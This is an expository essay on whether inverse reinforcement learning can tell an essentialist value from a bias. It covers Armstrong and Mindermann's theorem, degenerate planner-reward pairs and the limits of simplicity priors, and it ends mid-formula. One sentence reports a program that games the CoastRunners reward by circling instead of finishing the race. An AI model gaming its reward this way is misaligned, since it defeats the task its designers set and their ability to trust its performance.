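# Why observed behavior cannot by itself separate essentialist bias from essentialist value

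## Preferences for originals and how a machine learns preferences

Many people prefer an original object to a duplicate they could not tell apart from it. Psychologists study this preference as a fact about how minds represent objects, and philosophers ask what kind of value, if any, such objects have. The preference also poses a problem for computer scientists who build programs that infer what people want from their behavior. Someone who keeps the original may value its being the original, or she may want something else that the duplicate would supply equally well and be mistaken about how to get it.

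Ana keeps the wristwatch that her late father wore every day. A watchmaker offers to exchange it for a perfect duplicate, with the same movement, scratched glass and worn strap. She refuses, although she admits that she could not pick out her own watch if he shuffled the two. A software assistant stores and insures Ana's belongings, and replaces them when replacement is cheaper than protection. That rule is uncontroversial for a toaster. Now Ana is moving abroad, and sending the watch insured would cost more than having the duplicate waiting at her new address. The assistant must decide whether to protect the watch or replace it, using Ana's past behavior as evidence.

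Here, an *original* is an object with a particular history, called its *provenance* (who made, owned or touched it). A *duplicate* matches the original in every present physical property but lacks that history. Real duplicates are rarely this good, but assuming a perfect match removes the ordinary reasons for keeping an old watch instead of a duplicate, such as a better movement, and leaves provenance as the only difference.

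Ana's attitude is common. In *On Sentimental Value* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Gaïa Vu Ngoc describes a very similar case. Her grandmother's necklace matters to her because it was her grandmother's, and the same necklace found in a shop would not. She also reports a study that asked people which three items they would save from a burning house. Papers, money and computers were common answers, but about a third of the answers were photos, gifts, heirlooms and similar items.

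### What psychologists mean by essentialism

*Psychological essentialism* is the tendency to think that a thing has a hidden nature, beyond its visible properties, that makes it what it is. In her review *Childhood Essentialism*, the psychologist Susan Gelman applies the term to categories, such as when people intuitively believe that lions, gold or girls have an underlying reality that goes beyond how they look. She stresses that this is a claim about what people believe, not about how the world is. She also describes the essence as a placeholder, because someone can be sure that all lions have something inside them that makes them lions without knowing what it is. *Children, Object Value, and Persuasion* (Gelman and Echelbarger, 2019) illustrates the belief with a wolf cub. An essentialist expects the cub to grow into a ferocious beast even if it looks like a puppy and humans raise it.

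A father's watch doesn't fit this pattern well. Few people think all watches share an inner nature, and Gelman and Echelbarger hold that people do not essentialize cups and tables as they do wolves. With a single artifact, people attend to its history, which that particular object acquires, whereas an essence is inborn and shared by every member of a category. Their example is a plain, rather dingy white bag that Neil Armstrong used on the Apollo 11 mission and that his widow found in a closet after his death. Its looks and function don't explain why anyone would be excited by it. They also mention an artwork that gained value when the artist arranged to shred it right after its sale at auction, which damaged the object but made its provenance more interesting.

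Calling Ana's preference "essentialist" therefore uses the word loosely, but on Gelman and Echelbarger's account history resembles an essence because it is not obvious to the eye, it persists, and people often credit it with causal power. The last resemblance is somewhat suspect because it conflates two states of mind. Gelman, Noles and Stilwell (2014), in *Tracking the Actions and Possessions of Agents*, recall a well-known example from research on contagion, in which people are reluctant to wear a sweater that Hitler once wore and believe, perhaps only implicitly, that evil seeps into the wool and might affect the next wearer. Someone who thinks this has a false belief about what sweaters can do, whereas Ana may believe only that her father wore this watch and not the other one, which is true. Both would refuse an exchange that ignored the object's history.

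Not all psychologists think the ordinary collector cares only about an object's history. Bruce Hood, writing in *Boston Review*, holds that people prefer originals because they intuitively assume an underlying property that confers identity. An ordinary polystyrene cup becomes irreplaceable once people learn it was the last one Elvis Presley drank from, and he thinks that for many people, though not all, this involves more than the cup's history. Experiments provide evidence about how common each kind of preference is, but Ana's refusal alone is compatible with both.

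Gelman calls essentialism "a cognitive bias", and her examples are mistakes about categories, such as treating the Indian caste system as natural and immutable, or believing that two people of the same race are always genetically more alike than two people of different races. Ana can keep the watch without holding any such belief, so calling essentialism a bias in Gelman's sense does not settle whether Ana is making a mistake by keeping it.

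### Policies, reward functions and planners

To ask where a preference comes from, it helps to describe a person as a set of separate parts. For example, a man might walk to work along the river every morning although the main road is quicker.

His *policy* is a complete description of what he would do in every situation. It includes the river route his neighbors have seen him take on dry mornings, and also the routes he would take in snow, when late for a meeting, or with the footbridge closed, even if these situations never occur. His *reward function* is a numerical statement of what he values, which an assisting system would try to maximize. It might assign some number of points to each minute saved and some number to quiet, though he need not have any such numbers in his head. The *planner* is whatever turns the reward function into the policy, including his beliefs, reasoning, heuristics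 and errors.

This way of dividing a person up comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, who write that the planner "encodes all the rationality, irrationality, and biases of the human." Formally a planner *p* is a function. Give it a reward function *R* and it returns a policy π, so that

*p*(*R*) = π.

A planner *p* and a reward function *R* that together produce the observed policy are called a *decomposition* of that policy, or a compatible planner-reward pair. A *preference learner* is a system that infers a reward function from human behavior, choices or judgments. It only has to find *R*, but it cannot infer *R* from behavior without assuming something about *p*.

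The walker may like quiet and know that the river path is slower, or he may care only about saving time and wrongly believe that the main road takes longer. Both explanations fit every morning that anyone has watched, but they predict different behavior after a colleague shows him a map with the true walking times. Still, observing more situations would not always settle such questions. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even a complete policy, which specifies what an agent does in every situation, is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner.

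### Inferring a reward from behavior

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function, and the program learns by trial and error to act in ways that get a lot of reward. This works well for chess, where the reward can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Most everyday tasks are harder to score this way, because nobody knows quite what formula to write for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, and a formula that is nearly right can go badly wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a program that never finished the course in the boat-racing game CoastRunners because it had found a way to score highly by crashing round in circles.

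*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a family of methods that reverse this process by inferring a reward function from observed behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". The methods use a record of the situations a person was in and what she did in each, together with some knowledge, or at least some data, about how actions change situations. In many of them, the program guesses a reward function, computes how somebody with that reward function would behave, compares the result with the record, adjusts the guess and repeats the process.

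The second step of that loop needs a planner, which the program's designer has to supply. The simplest choice is Ng and Russell's "optimal" planner. A popular, looser choice is *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people choose better options more often and make only random errors. In the usual formula, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value. A walker who found two routes equally good would take each half the time, and the better one route became, the more rarely he would take the other. Because this model allows only for random errors, a program that uses it will mistake a consistent error for a preference. The man with the wrong idea about the main road takes the river route every morning, so the program will infer that he loves rivers.

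The method's largest published application is in route choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the field and of an older, related one in economics, describes a system trained on 110 million Google Maps trips. The system estimated how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and recommendations based on the estimate improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. An earlier program of the same kind, trained on Pittsburgh taxi drivers, correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the routes in a sample kept back for testing. These are real successes, but accurate prediction does not show that a program has identified what drivers value, because a program that credits drivers with a taste for a road they merely overrate will still predict their turns well.

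A program that only has to predict what a person will do can copy the person's behavior without learning a reward function. *Imitation learning* does this from enough pairs of situation and action, without assuming that any of the behavior is sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann say people prefer to learn a reward when the system must outperform humans, carry over to new environments or be interpretable. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, considered the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

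Rawat and Rust recount an experiment that illustrates the point about new environments. Researchers trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk by imitation, then disabled two of its legs. It failed completely, because it had learned only a way of moving its legs. When the researchers instead extracted a reward function from the demonstrations, in a form designed to carry over to new conditions, the disabled ant had a goal to pursue and could develop a crawling gait.

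Ana's assistant is in a similar position. It has seen her refuse the watchmaker, and it may have seen her wind the watch and put it away at night. It has never seen her choose what to carry out of a burning house or how much to spend on a shipment abroad, and a record of her past actions gives it little guidance in either case. A reward function would cover both. It would also let the assistant avoid Ana's mistakes, which a copy of her behavior would repeat, but only if the assistant can tell which of her actions are mistakes and which reflect what she wants.

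### Value in the reward, bias in the planner

Ana's refusal could come from *essentialist value*, where the reward function itself gives weight to an object's being the original, or from *essentialist bias*, where the planner favors the original although the reward function gives that no weight. If it comes from value, her reward function counts the fact that her father wore this watch, along with telling the time and saving money. If it comes from bias, her reward function leaves that fact out, and something goes wrong between what she values and what she does. She might falsely believe that the steel retains something of him, or she might refuse every exchange of old things out of habit.

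These definitions don't imply that Ana's preference is of one kind or the other, and it could be some of each. In *Sentimental Value*, Fletcher (2009) borrows the philosopher Joel Feinberg's example of a man so attached to an old shirt that he wears it in freezing gales. He may well value the shirt for its history and still be wrong to wear it in that weather.

A preference for the original can also reflect neither essentialist bias nor essentialist value. Suppose Ana's reward function counts only comfort, and a watch comforts her only while she believes it was her father's. She would lose that comfort if she knew the watch had been swapped, so keeping the original is a sensible way to preserve it and involves no error. Value and bias are clearly distinct only when the duplicate would give her everything else she cares about, including comfort.

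Fletcher argues that comfort cannot fully explain such attachments. He defines a thing as having sentimental value when it is valuable for its own sake because of certain of its relations, such as having belonged to a family member. The rival view is that it is valuable only as a means to pleasure or pleasant memories. Against this, he observes that people refuse to trade these things for a slightly more efficient source of the same pleasure. When they do give one up for some large benefit, they can reasonably regret the loss, which would make little sense if they had just exchanged a smaller amount of a good for a larger amount of the same good. People also cherish things that belonged to the dead while knowing that they would be less unhappy without them. Fletcher doubts that any argument here can be conclusive, and an opponent could attribute the refusals and the regret to the planner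 too. His case depends on the claim that the regret is reasonable. That claim is a *normative assumption*, meaning one about what a person values or what counts as rational that observation alone cannot supply.

Philosophers also ask whether it is fitting to value an object for its own sake because of whom it belonged to. Vu Ngoc, in the Blog of the APA, leaves this open. She worries about a character called Jeanne, who treasures things because of her love for someone, when that love may be excessive or undeserved. Preference learning addresses a different question, because a reward function represents what a person values, and Jeanne may value her boxes of keepsakes whether or not she ought to.

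A helper should serve a person's values and correct her biases, so what the assistant should do about Ana's watch depends on which of the two explains her refusal of the duplicate. If she values the fact that the watch was her father's, the assistant should pay for the insured shipment and turn down the duplicate, even though it is cheap. If her refusal is a bias, paying for the shipment wastes her money, and the assistant should buy the duplicate or at least explain to her that the old watch gives her nothing the new one would not.

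Computer scientists measure how bad such a mistake is by its *regret*, the reward lost by acting as one did instead of in the best available way. If Ana is merely biased and the assistant protects the watch, the regret is the amount by which the shipment cost more than the duplicate. If she values the original and the assistant replaces it, the regret is the weight her reward function gives to her father's having worn it, minus the money saved. This second loss is irreversible once the assistant has thrown the watch out, whereas Ana can earn back a shipping fee.

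## Why complete knowledge of behavior leaves the reward open

Observing more of its owner's choices would not alone let an assistant tell her values from her biases. Armstrong and Mindermann proved their theorem for a learner that already knows what a person would choose in every possible situation.

### The formal setting

The person acts in an environment that consists of a set of states *S* (the situations she can be in), a finite set of actions *A*, a starting state, and a transition function *T*. The number *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that she ends up in state *s*′ after taking action *a* in state *s*. This is a Markov decision process without the usual reward function, which the learner has to find.

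A reward function *R*: *S* × *A* → [−1, 1] assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of a state and an action. Every function of this form is a candidate. A policy π assigns one action to each state, and π̇ is the person's actual policy. A state can include the whole history up to that point, so a policy can describe someone who reacts to something that happened last year. It can also describe someone who acts on a whim, because, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, the setting can imitate random-looking behavior.

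The planner *p* must return a policy for rewards the person doesn't have as well as for the one she does, so it describes how someone with her mix of skill and error would behave whatever she wanted. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with her behavior when *p*(*R*) = π̇.

The learner knows both π̇ and the environment perfectly. It can predict each of her actions, so it learns nothing from watching another. No real system knows this much, but the assumption sets aside every difficulty that comes from having too little data, so we can see whether any others remain.

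### Any reward fits any behavior

The important half of the paper's Theorem 1 is that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π.

For any reward function *R*, some planner returns the policy π when it receives *R*, because we can let *p* be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The other half of the theorem is that if a planner can produce π, then some reward function makes it do so, which is true by the definition of "can produce". Armstrong and Mindermann call the whole proof trivial.

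The smallest possible case has one state and two actions. Ben is in his kitchen in the morning and can make tea or coffee. His reward function assigns a number to each drink, and his policy is always to make tea. Perhaps tea is worth 1 to him and coffee −1, and his planner picks the drink with the higher number. Or tea is worth −1 and coffee 1, and his planner picks the drink with the lower number. A planner that returns "tea" regardless of the rewards fits both of these reward functions, and it also fits one that assigns 0.3 to each drink.

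Ben's choice of tea rules out some combinations of planner and reward. He can't have a planner that always returns "coffee", and he can't combine a preference for coffee with a planner that picks the option with the higher reward. Someone who already knew his planner could therefore learn a good deal about his reward from the choice. But on its own, the choice rules out no reward function, so it can't determine his planner and reward together.

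More situations don't help. Add a state in which the milk has run out, and another in which a guest asks for coffee. Ben's policy becomes a longer list, and the planner that ignores its input now has a longer list to return. Nobody believes that people work like this, with a desire for coffee that has no connection to anything they do. But the theorem only requires that such a planner exist, and whoever rejects it as absurd needs a reason that Ben's behavior doesn't supply. (Simplicity is the obvious candidate, and the paper's main result is about whether it works.)

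### What the ignorance can cost

Perhaps the assistant could accept that it doesn't know the reward and act cautiously. There is a limit to how much caution can achieve, which Armstrong and Mindermann take from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. Write *V*<sub>*R*</sub><sup>π</sup>(*s*) for the total reward that a policy π can expect to collect from state *s* onward if the reward function is *R*, and *V*\*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*) for the total that the best policy would collect. The regret of π is the difference:

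Reg(π, *R*)(*s*) = *V*\*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*) − *V*<sub>*R*</sub><sup>π</sup>(*s*).

Now let π be the assistant's policy instead of the person's. Whatever π is,

max<sub>*R*</sub> Reg(π, *R*)(*s*) ≥ ½ · max<sub>π′, *R*</sub> Reg(π′, *R*)(*s*).

The left side is the assistant's largest regret under any reward function, and the right side is half the largest regret that any policy π′ could have under any reward function.

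This follows from pairing each reward function with its negative. Let *R* be the reward function for which the best and worst policies are furthest apart, and let *D* be the distance between them, which is the largest possible regret. If the assistant's policy falls short of the best by *x* under *R*, it lies *D* − *x* above the worst. Changing the sign of every reward makes the worst policy the best, so under −*R* the same policy falls short by *D* − *x*. Since *x* and *D* − *x* add up to *D*, at least one of them is *D*/2 or more. The assistant can't find out from the person's behavior which of the two reward functions she has, because by Theorem 1 both fit it.

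In Ben's kitchen the largest possible regret is 2, the distance from 1 to −1. An assistant that makes him tea loses nothing if he likes tea and 2 if he secretly hates it. Making coffee has the opposite risk. If the assistant tosses a coin each morning, it loses half of that maximum on average in either case, which is 1, and it can't guarantee a smaller loss. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a later theorem of the same kind. In its example, either of two states might be the one that gives reward, and the best an agent can do is alternate between them and lose half of the attainable reward.

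Everitt and colleagues studied a different defect, a reward signal that may be corrupt. Their learner is like a household robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower and registers the maximum reward. If the robot bakes cakes instead, it has to consider that the cake reward might be the corrupt one and the shower reward genuine. In Ben's case, his behavior corresponds to the corrupt signal and his planner to the corruption.

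One reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, thought this transfer could not have taken much work and advised putting less emphasis on it. That seems fair. Everitt and colleagues had already called their own theorem unsurprising, since a learner that allows for every possible corruption has in effect no connection left between what it observes and what is true. The bound concerns the worst case. Behavior alone cannot guarantee that an assistant will lose less than half of what is at stake, but this doesn't imply that assistants will usually lose that much, or that tea drinkers who hate tea are common.

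### Two milder ambiguities

Researchers knew long before 2018 that behavior does not fully determine the reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two sources of this ambiguity, neither as serious as the one in Theorem 1.

One is a matter of units. If someone's rewards for four states are 1, 2, 3 and 4, then rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 would lead her to do exactly the same things, just as it makes no difference whether she counts her money in dollars or cents. Amin and Singh call this *representational* unidentifiability. It is harmless, because adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number leaves the order of her preferences alone. (They put a special case under the same heading: a person who is indifferent to everything might do anything, so no observation can exclude indifference.)

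The other source is a shortage of environments, which Amin and Singh call *experimental* unidentifiability. If a mouse always runs to the left arm of a maze, where there is both food and a warm nest, its behavior in that maze can't show which of them attracts it. An experimenter can find out by using a second maze with the food on the left and the nest on the right. They prove that an experimenter who can design the environments can recover the reward function as fully as is theoretically possible, and that the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically.

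Later work specifies the size of the gap for noisily rational agents that also look ahead. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that behavior in a single environment fixes the reward only up to a "state-dependent potential". This works like a bonus that a person collects on entering a room and gives back, adjusted for the delay, on leaving it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) count what is missing in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. With *n* states and *k* actions, a reward function consists of *n* × *k* numbers, but a policy supplies only *n* × (*k* − 1), because the probabilities of the actions in each state must add up to 1. This leaves one number per state undetermined. If the observer sees the same agent in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different rates of discounting the future, only a single constant remains undetermined.

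These strong positive results all assume that the agent is optimal, or optimal apart from a known kind of noise. Suppose Ben makes tea on 70 percent of mornings and coffee on the rest. If he is noisily rational, with the noise set at a standard level, his reward for tea exceeds his reward for coffee by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If he instead consistently tends to pick what is worse for him, his reward for coffee is higher by the same amount. Observing Ben in other kitchens won't separate the two accounts, because reversing both his reward and his tendency leaves his behavior unchanged in every kitchen. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a third kind of unidentifiability, which arises when the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is.

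### How economists and computer scientists get an answer anyway

Economists have inferred preferences from behavior for decades, and their methods produce definite numbers. In the models Rawat and Rust survey, a person's behavior depends on three unknowns: her reward function, her beliefs about what her actions will lead to, and her discount factor, meaning how much she cares about the future. The identification problem is whether one can infer all three from her behavior. In general one can't, because behavior provides too little information. By Rawat and Rust's count, a model with ten states and three actions has 321 unknown numbers, and behavior supplies only 20 independent numbers to infer them from.

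Because behavior alone doesn't determine the reward, researchers add assumptions. They often treat the discount factor as known. They assume *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, so researchers can measure the probabilities instead of the beliefs. They may also fix the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. For instance, a study of people who read serialized fiction online sets the reward for quitting the story at zero and measures the other rewards relative to it.

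Rawat and Rust describe the anchor assumption as "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model can still fit the observed behavior perfectly, and it will fail only when somebody uses it to predict what people would do under new conditions. In their extreme example, the model's reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This model reproduces everything the person does, but its rewards generally differ from the person's own.

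Researchers can sometimes separate beliefs from rewards. Professional tennis players choose where to aim their serves, and the rules of tennis make it reasonable to assume that winning the game is worth 1 to the server and losing it 0. Given this reward and some restrictions on the form that beliefs can take, researchers can infer from the direction of the serves what the players believe about their chances. Rawat and Rust report that the researchers who did this concluded that the players serve suboptimally because their beliefs are distorted. Ana's assistant needs to reach this kind of conclusion, which places the error in the planner and not in the reward. But doing so depends on knowing the reward in advance, and Ben's tea drinking has no equivalent of the rules of tennis to indicate what tea is worth to him. Rawat and Rust add that there is relatively little work on inferring the rewards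 of boundedly rational people, or on telling whether such people have irrational beliefs or are unable to optimize.

The same difficulty affects the training of chatbots. Developers show people two answers, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to the votes. Under the usual model, an even split suggests that the answers are about equally good. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) points out that the difference may instead be large but hard to notice. In his model, the log-odds of a vote for the first answer equal a default tendency plus the product of the voter's attention and the true difference in value. An even split means log-odds of 0, which could come from two equally good answers and no default. It could also come from a difference of 2 in favor of the first answer, with attention of 0.5 and a default of −1 because the second answer sounds more confident. Xing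 proves that for any values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the votes exactly. Collecting more votes would therefore measure the split more precisely without showing what caused it.

### Christiano's "easy goal inference problem"

The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached much the same point without a theorem, in an essay included in the AI Alignment Forum's series on value learning. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants. He calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes all the practical obstacles, but he thinks it remains wide open.

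His reason is that machine learning researchers normally improve a model by making it more accurate, which isn't enough here. A perfectly accurate model of the person is just the lookup table again, and an assistant that used it would only imitate her. To do better than she does, the assistant needs to know which entries in the table are mistakes, and making the model more accurate doesn't identify them. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair."

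Another of the NIPS reviewers objected, roughly, that people usually use inverse reinforcement learning to copy an agent that is already good at a task, that everyone knows the reward is ambiguous, and that existing methods perform well enough anyway. This is right for many tasks. Christiano agrees that the problem is solvable in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people act more or less rationally and a simple model of error is roughly correct. He doubts that the approach extends to designing a city or running a company, where people hope a machine would decide better than the available experts.

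He is also pessimistic about writing the error model by hand. People depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals in ways that aren't just random noise, and he expects a full description of those departures to be about as hard to write as a complete description of human behavior. He doesn't think asking what the human brain is optimizing would help, since the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which isn't the kind of answer people are looking for.

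### Behavior, values and Hume's gap

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of the is-ought problem in moral philosophy. David Hume complained about writers who move from statements about what *is* the case to statements about what *ought* to be, and philosophers commonly take the lesson to be that no set of purely factual premises entails a moral conclusion. Here, behavior corresponds to the "is" and the reward function to the "ought". Inferring the reward function from behavior requires an extra premise, in this case an assumption about the planner.

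They also put the point in terms of probability. To work out how strongly a policy π supports a reward function *R*, a learner has to average over planners:

*P*(π | *R*) = Σ<sub>*p*</sub> *P*(π | *R*, *p*) *P*(*p*).

The term *P*(π | *R*, *p*) is straightforward because a planner and a reward function together determine the policy. But *P*(*p*), the probability of each planner before any observation, has to come from something other than the observed behavior. Suppose a learner considers it equally likely that Ben prefers tea or coffee, and assigns 99 percent probability to a planner that picks the better drink and 1 percent to one that picks the worse. On learning that he always makes tea, it assigns 99 percent probability to his preferring tea. If the two planner probabilities were swapped, it would assign 99 percent probability to his preferring coffee. Because the learner already knows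 Ben's whole policy, further observation of his choices would not change either result.

So the comparison holds for the structure of the argument, because in both cases the premises lack something that more premises of the same kind won't supply. It is less convincing as an account of what is missing. Hume's gap lies between facts of every kind and what ought to be, whereas Theorem 1 concerns only facts about behavior. That Ben likes tea seems to be a fact about Ben, and the theorem does not show that evidence about how he arrives at his decisions would be equally useless. The theorem also doesn't address the second step, from "Ben wants tea" to "the assistant ought to make him tea", which looks much more like the one that bothered Hume.

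Armstrong would probably dispute that Ben's liking tea is a plain fact. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* he holds that having preferences is not a fact about the world but an interpretation that an observer chooses to adopt for some purpose. It feels like a fact because humans instinctively interpret one another in much the same way. If he is right, the analogy with Hume is closer than it looks, but his view is a further philosophical claim that the theorem doesn't establish. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an informal version of the argument, opens by declaring that humans have no values unless one makes strong assumptions about their rationality. The proof supports the weaker claim that, without such assumptions, behavior doesn't reveal which values they have.

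Whichever view is correct, the choice between reward functions has consequences that a choice between equivalent scientific theories lacks. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes identical predictions. It doesn't matter that no data can favor one over the other, because a physicist could use either equally well. Two reward functions that fit Ben's behavior equally well also make the same predictions about what he will do, but they imply different actions for an assistant that is about to make his breakfast.

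## Whether choosing the simplest explanation settles the matter

Most of the planners and reward functions that fit Ben's behavior look absurd. The obvious rule for making a machine reject them is Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the razor fails here, though they prove only part of that claim.

### How simplicity helps a learner

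Theorem 1 resembles the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning, which show, roughly, that a learner can't learn anything if it favors no possibility over any other. Suppose someone sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 and must guess the next. Any number could follow, and if all continuations are equally likely, the first four numbers don't help predict the fifth. The usual remedy is to give simple possibilities more weight. "Count up in twos" is a shorter rule than "count up in twos, but make the fifth number 77", so the learner bets on 10. Engineers do something similar, called regularization, when they penalize a model for being complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that regularization works on so many kinds of data because the world contains structured processes of limited complexity, which make some data sets much more likely than others.

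*The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) defends simplicity in learning theory as "a pragmatic base for practical algorithms", not as proof that simple hypotheses are true. A pragmatic defense needs some way to check the results. Someone who bets that the next number in a sequence is 10 can check when it appears, but a learner that already knows Ben's whole policy has no further behavior against which to test its explanation.

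*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* distinguishes two uses of Occam's razor. It can be used to choose between theories whose predictions have matched so far but may differ later, or between theories whose predictions will never differ. A learner that knows Ben's whole policy faces only the second kind of choice. That choice is harmless in physics, but not when an assistant will act on the result.

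### Measuring simplicity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million nines has low complexity, because one line of code can print it. A list of a million rolls of a ten-sided die almost certainly has high complexity, because it has no pattern that would let a much shorter program print it. A learner with a *simplicity prior* halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit in its shortest program.

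The length of the shortest program that outputs a string depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a constant, because a program can include a translator. No program can compute this length, the string's complexity, for every string. *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* (2026) gives the standard proof. If such a program existed, a short program could use it to find and print the first string whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. That short program would be far shorter than a billion bits, which contradicts the string's complexity.

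No real learner can reliably find the simplest explanation of anything complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann are again considering an ideal learner, which knows the person's whole policy and the complexity of every compatible planner-reward pair.

### Three degenerate pairs

Suppose Ben makes tea on ordinary mornings and coffee when the milk has run out or a guest asks for it. Call this policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three *degenerate* pairs, which reproduce a policy exactly but don't capture anything a human would recognize as the person's preferences.

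One explanation combines the planner that ignores its input (the *indifferent planner*) with a reward function that is zero everywhere. On this account, Ben wants nothing and makes his drinks mechanically.

Another uses a *greedy planner*, *p*<sub>g</sub>, which picks whatever action has the highest immediate reward in each state. Its partner is a reward for following the policy:

*R*<sub>π</sub>(*s*, *a*) = 1 if *a* = π(*s*), and 0 otherwise.

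Ben now gets a point for drinking tea on ordinary mornings, a point for drinking coffee when the milk has run out, and so on. He is perfectly rational and wants only to do what he does.

The last pair, the double negation of the greedy one, implies that Ben gets every decision wrong. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that maps each reward function to the policy *p* gives for its negative, so that (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). The planner −*p*<sub>g</sub> picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. Given −*R*<sub>π</sub>, which assigns −1 to whatever Ben does and 0 to everything else, it returns π again because the two minus signs cancel.

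An assistant would behave very differently under each of these three reward functions. Under the zero reward, all outcomes score the same, so it could do anything, including burn down the kitchen. Under *R*<sub>π</sub>, it would help Ben do exactly what he already does and never correct a mistake. Under −*R*<sub>π</sub>, it would try to stop him from making tea.

### What Propositions 7 and 8 establish

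Proposition 7 states that all three degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair compatible with the policy. The proof builds them from that simplest pair, whatever it is. Applying its planner to its reward function produces π. The indifferent pair then needs only an instruction to return π regardless of the input, along with the zero reward. The greedy pair needs the definition of *p*<sub>g</sub> and an instruction to give one point for following π. The double negation puts a minus sign on the greedy pair's planner and another on its reward. Each addition lengthens the program slightly, by an amount that doesn't depend on how complicated Ben is. If the simplest pair took a million bits, the degenerate ones might take a few hundred more.

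This assumes a "reasonable" language, meaning one in which those basic operations are short to write. In the pseudocode of an early draft (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018, *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*), each operation takes two to five lines once a program for the policy exists. The condition is needed because complexity depends on the language. Somebody could make the right answer the simplest by designing a language in which a single symbol stands for Ben's true planner and reward, but they would have to know the right answer already.

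Proposition 8 applies to every pair of planner and reward (*p*, *R*) that produces the policy, including the one a sensible observer would choose. The pair (−*p*, −*R*) produces the same policy, and in a reasonable language it has nearly the same complexity. So for any plausible account of what Ben wants, another account is about as simple and says that he wants the exact opposite and plans to avoid getting what he wants. An assistant that acts on the wrong account serves Ben as badly as it can.

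Simplicity is much more useful once the planner is fixed. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes work by Orseau and colleagues on telling goal-directed agents from devices. They gave more weight to simple reward functions and assumed that an agent picks its best action, apart from occasional random ones. That assumption excludes the indifferent planner and the one that picks the worst action. A reward for following the policy would still fit the behavior, but any simpler reward that also fits would get more weight.

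### Counting computing time

The greedy pair is short but inefficient. To find the action that scores 1, *p*<sub>g</sub> has to test every available action, and each test runs Ben's whole policy again. A better measure of complexity might count running time as well as length. One version adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, and another adds the running time itself.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show that neither version helps. The indifferent planner doesn't use its reward function, so it runs about as fast as the policy does. The greedy planner requires the extra assumption that planners can read a reward function's source code and not just its values. It can then check whether the code has the form "one point for following this policy" and, if so, run the policy once and return the result.

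Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward, as others have suggested, would still allow a degenerate pair, because the greedy planner is about as simple as a planner can be and the zero reward is as simple as a reward function can be. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But a new pair, in which Ben is indifferent before noon and greedy afterwards, could meet this requirement by spreading the complexity over both components. Armstrong and Mindermann don't prove that this hybrid is simpler than a reasonable pair, but they see no reason to expect otherwise. They add that most such proposals they have heard come from a wish to escape the theorem rather than from a principled view of planners and rewards.

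### Conjecture 9 and the information argument

Proposition 7 establishes that the degenerate pairs are near the minimum of complexity, but not which pair is simplest. The simplest could still be the pair a sensible human would choose. Armstrong and Mindermann think it isn't. They conjecture that the humanly reasonable pair is considerably more complex than the simplest compatible ones (Conjecture 9), and they give qualitative arguments for this but no proof.

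The main argument, from *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, is that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than her behavior or even her full policy. For example, a man makes a mistake when he overpays for a sofa because the first price he saw was high, but not when he pays extra for chocolates that taste better. The reasonable pair of biases and preferences includes this difference, which a list of his purchases leaves out.

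The early draft makes this precise with a function *B*, which compares the immediate reward of what the person does in each state with the best immediate reward on offer:

*B*(*s*) = *R*(*s*, π(*s*)) − max<sub>*a*</sub> *R*(*s*, *a*).

For the indifferent and greedy pairs, *B* is 0 in every state, and for the double negation it is always −1. For a reasonable pair it varies in a complicated way, partly because people make mistakes and partly because they go to the dentist, giving up comfort now for something better later. Write *K*(π) for the complexity of the policy and *K*(*B* | π) for the length of the shortest program that outputs *B* when it receives π as input. A pair (*p*, *R*) determines both π and *B*, so by the chain rule for Kolmogorov complexity, and ignoring small terms,

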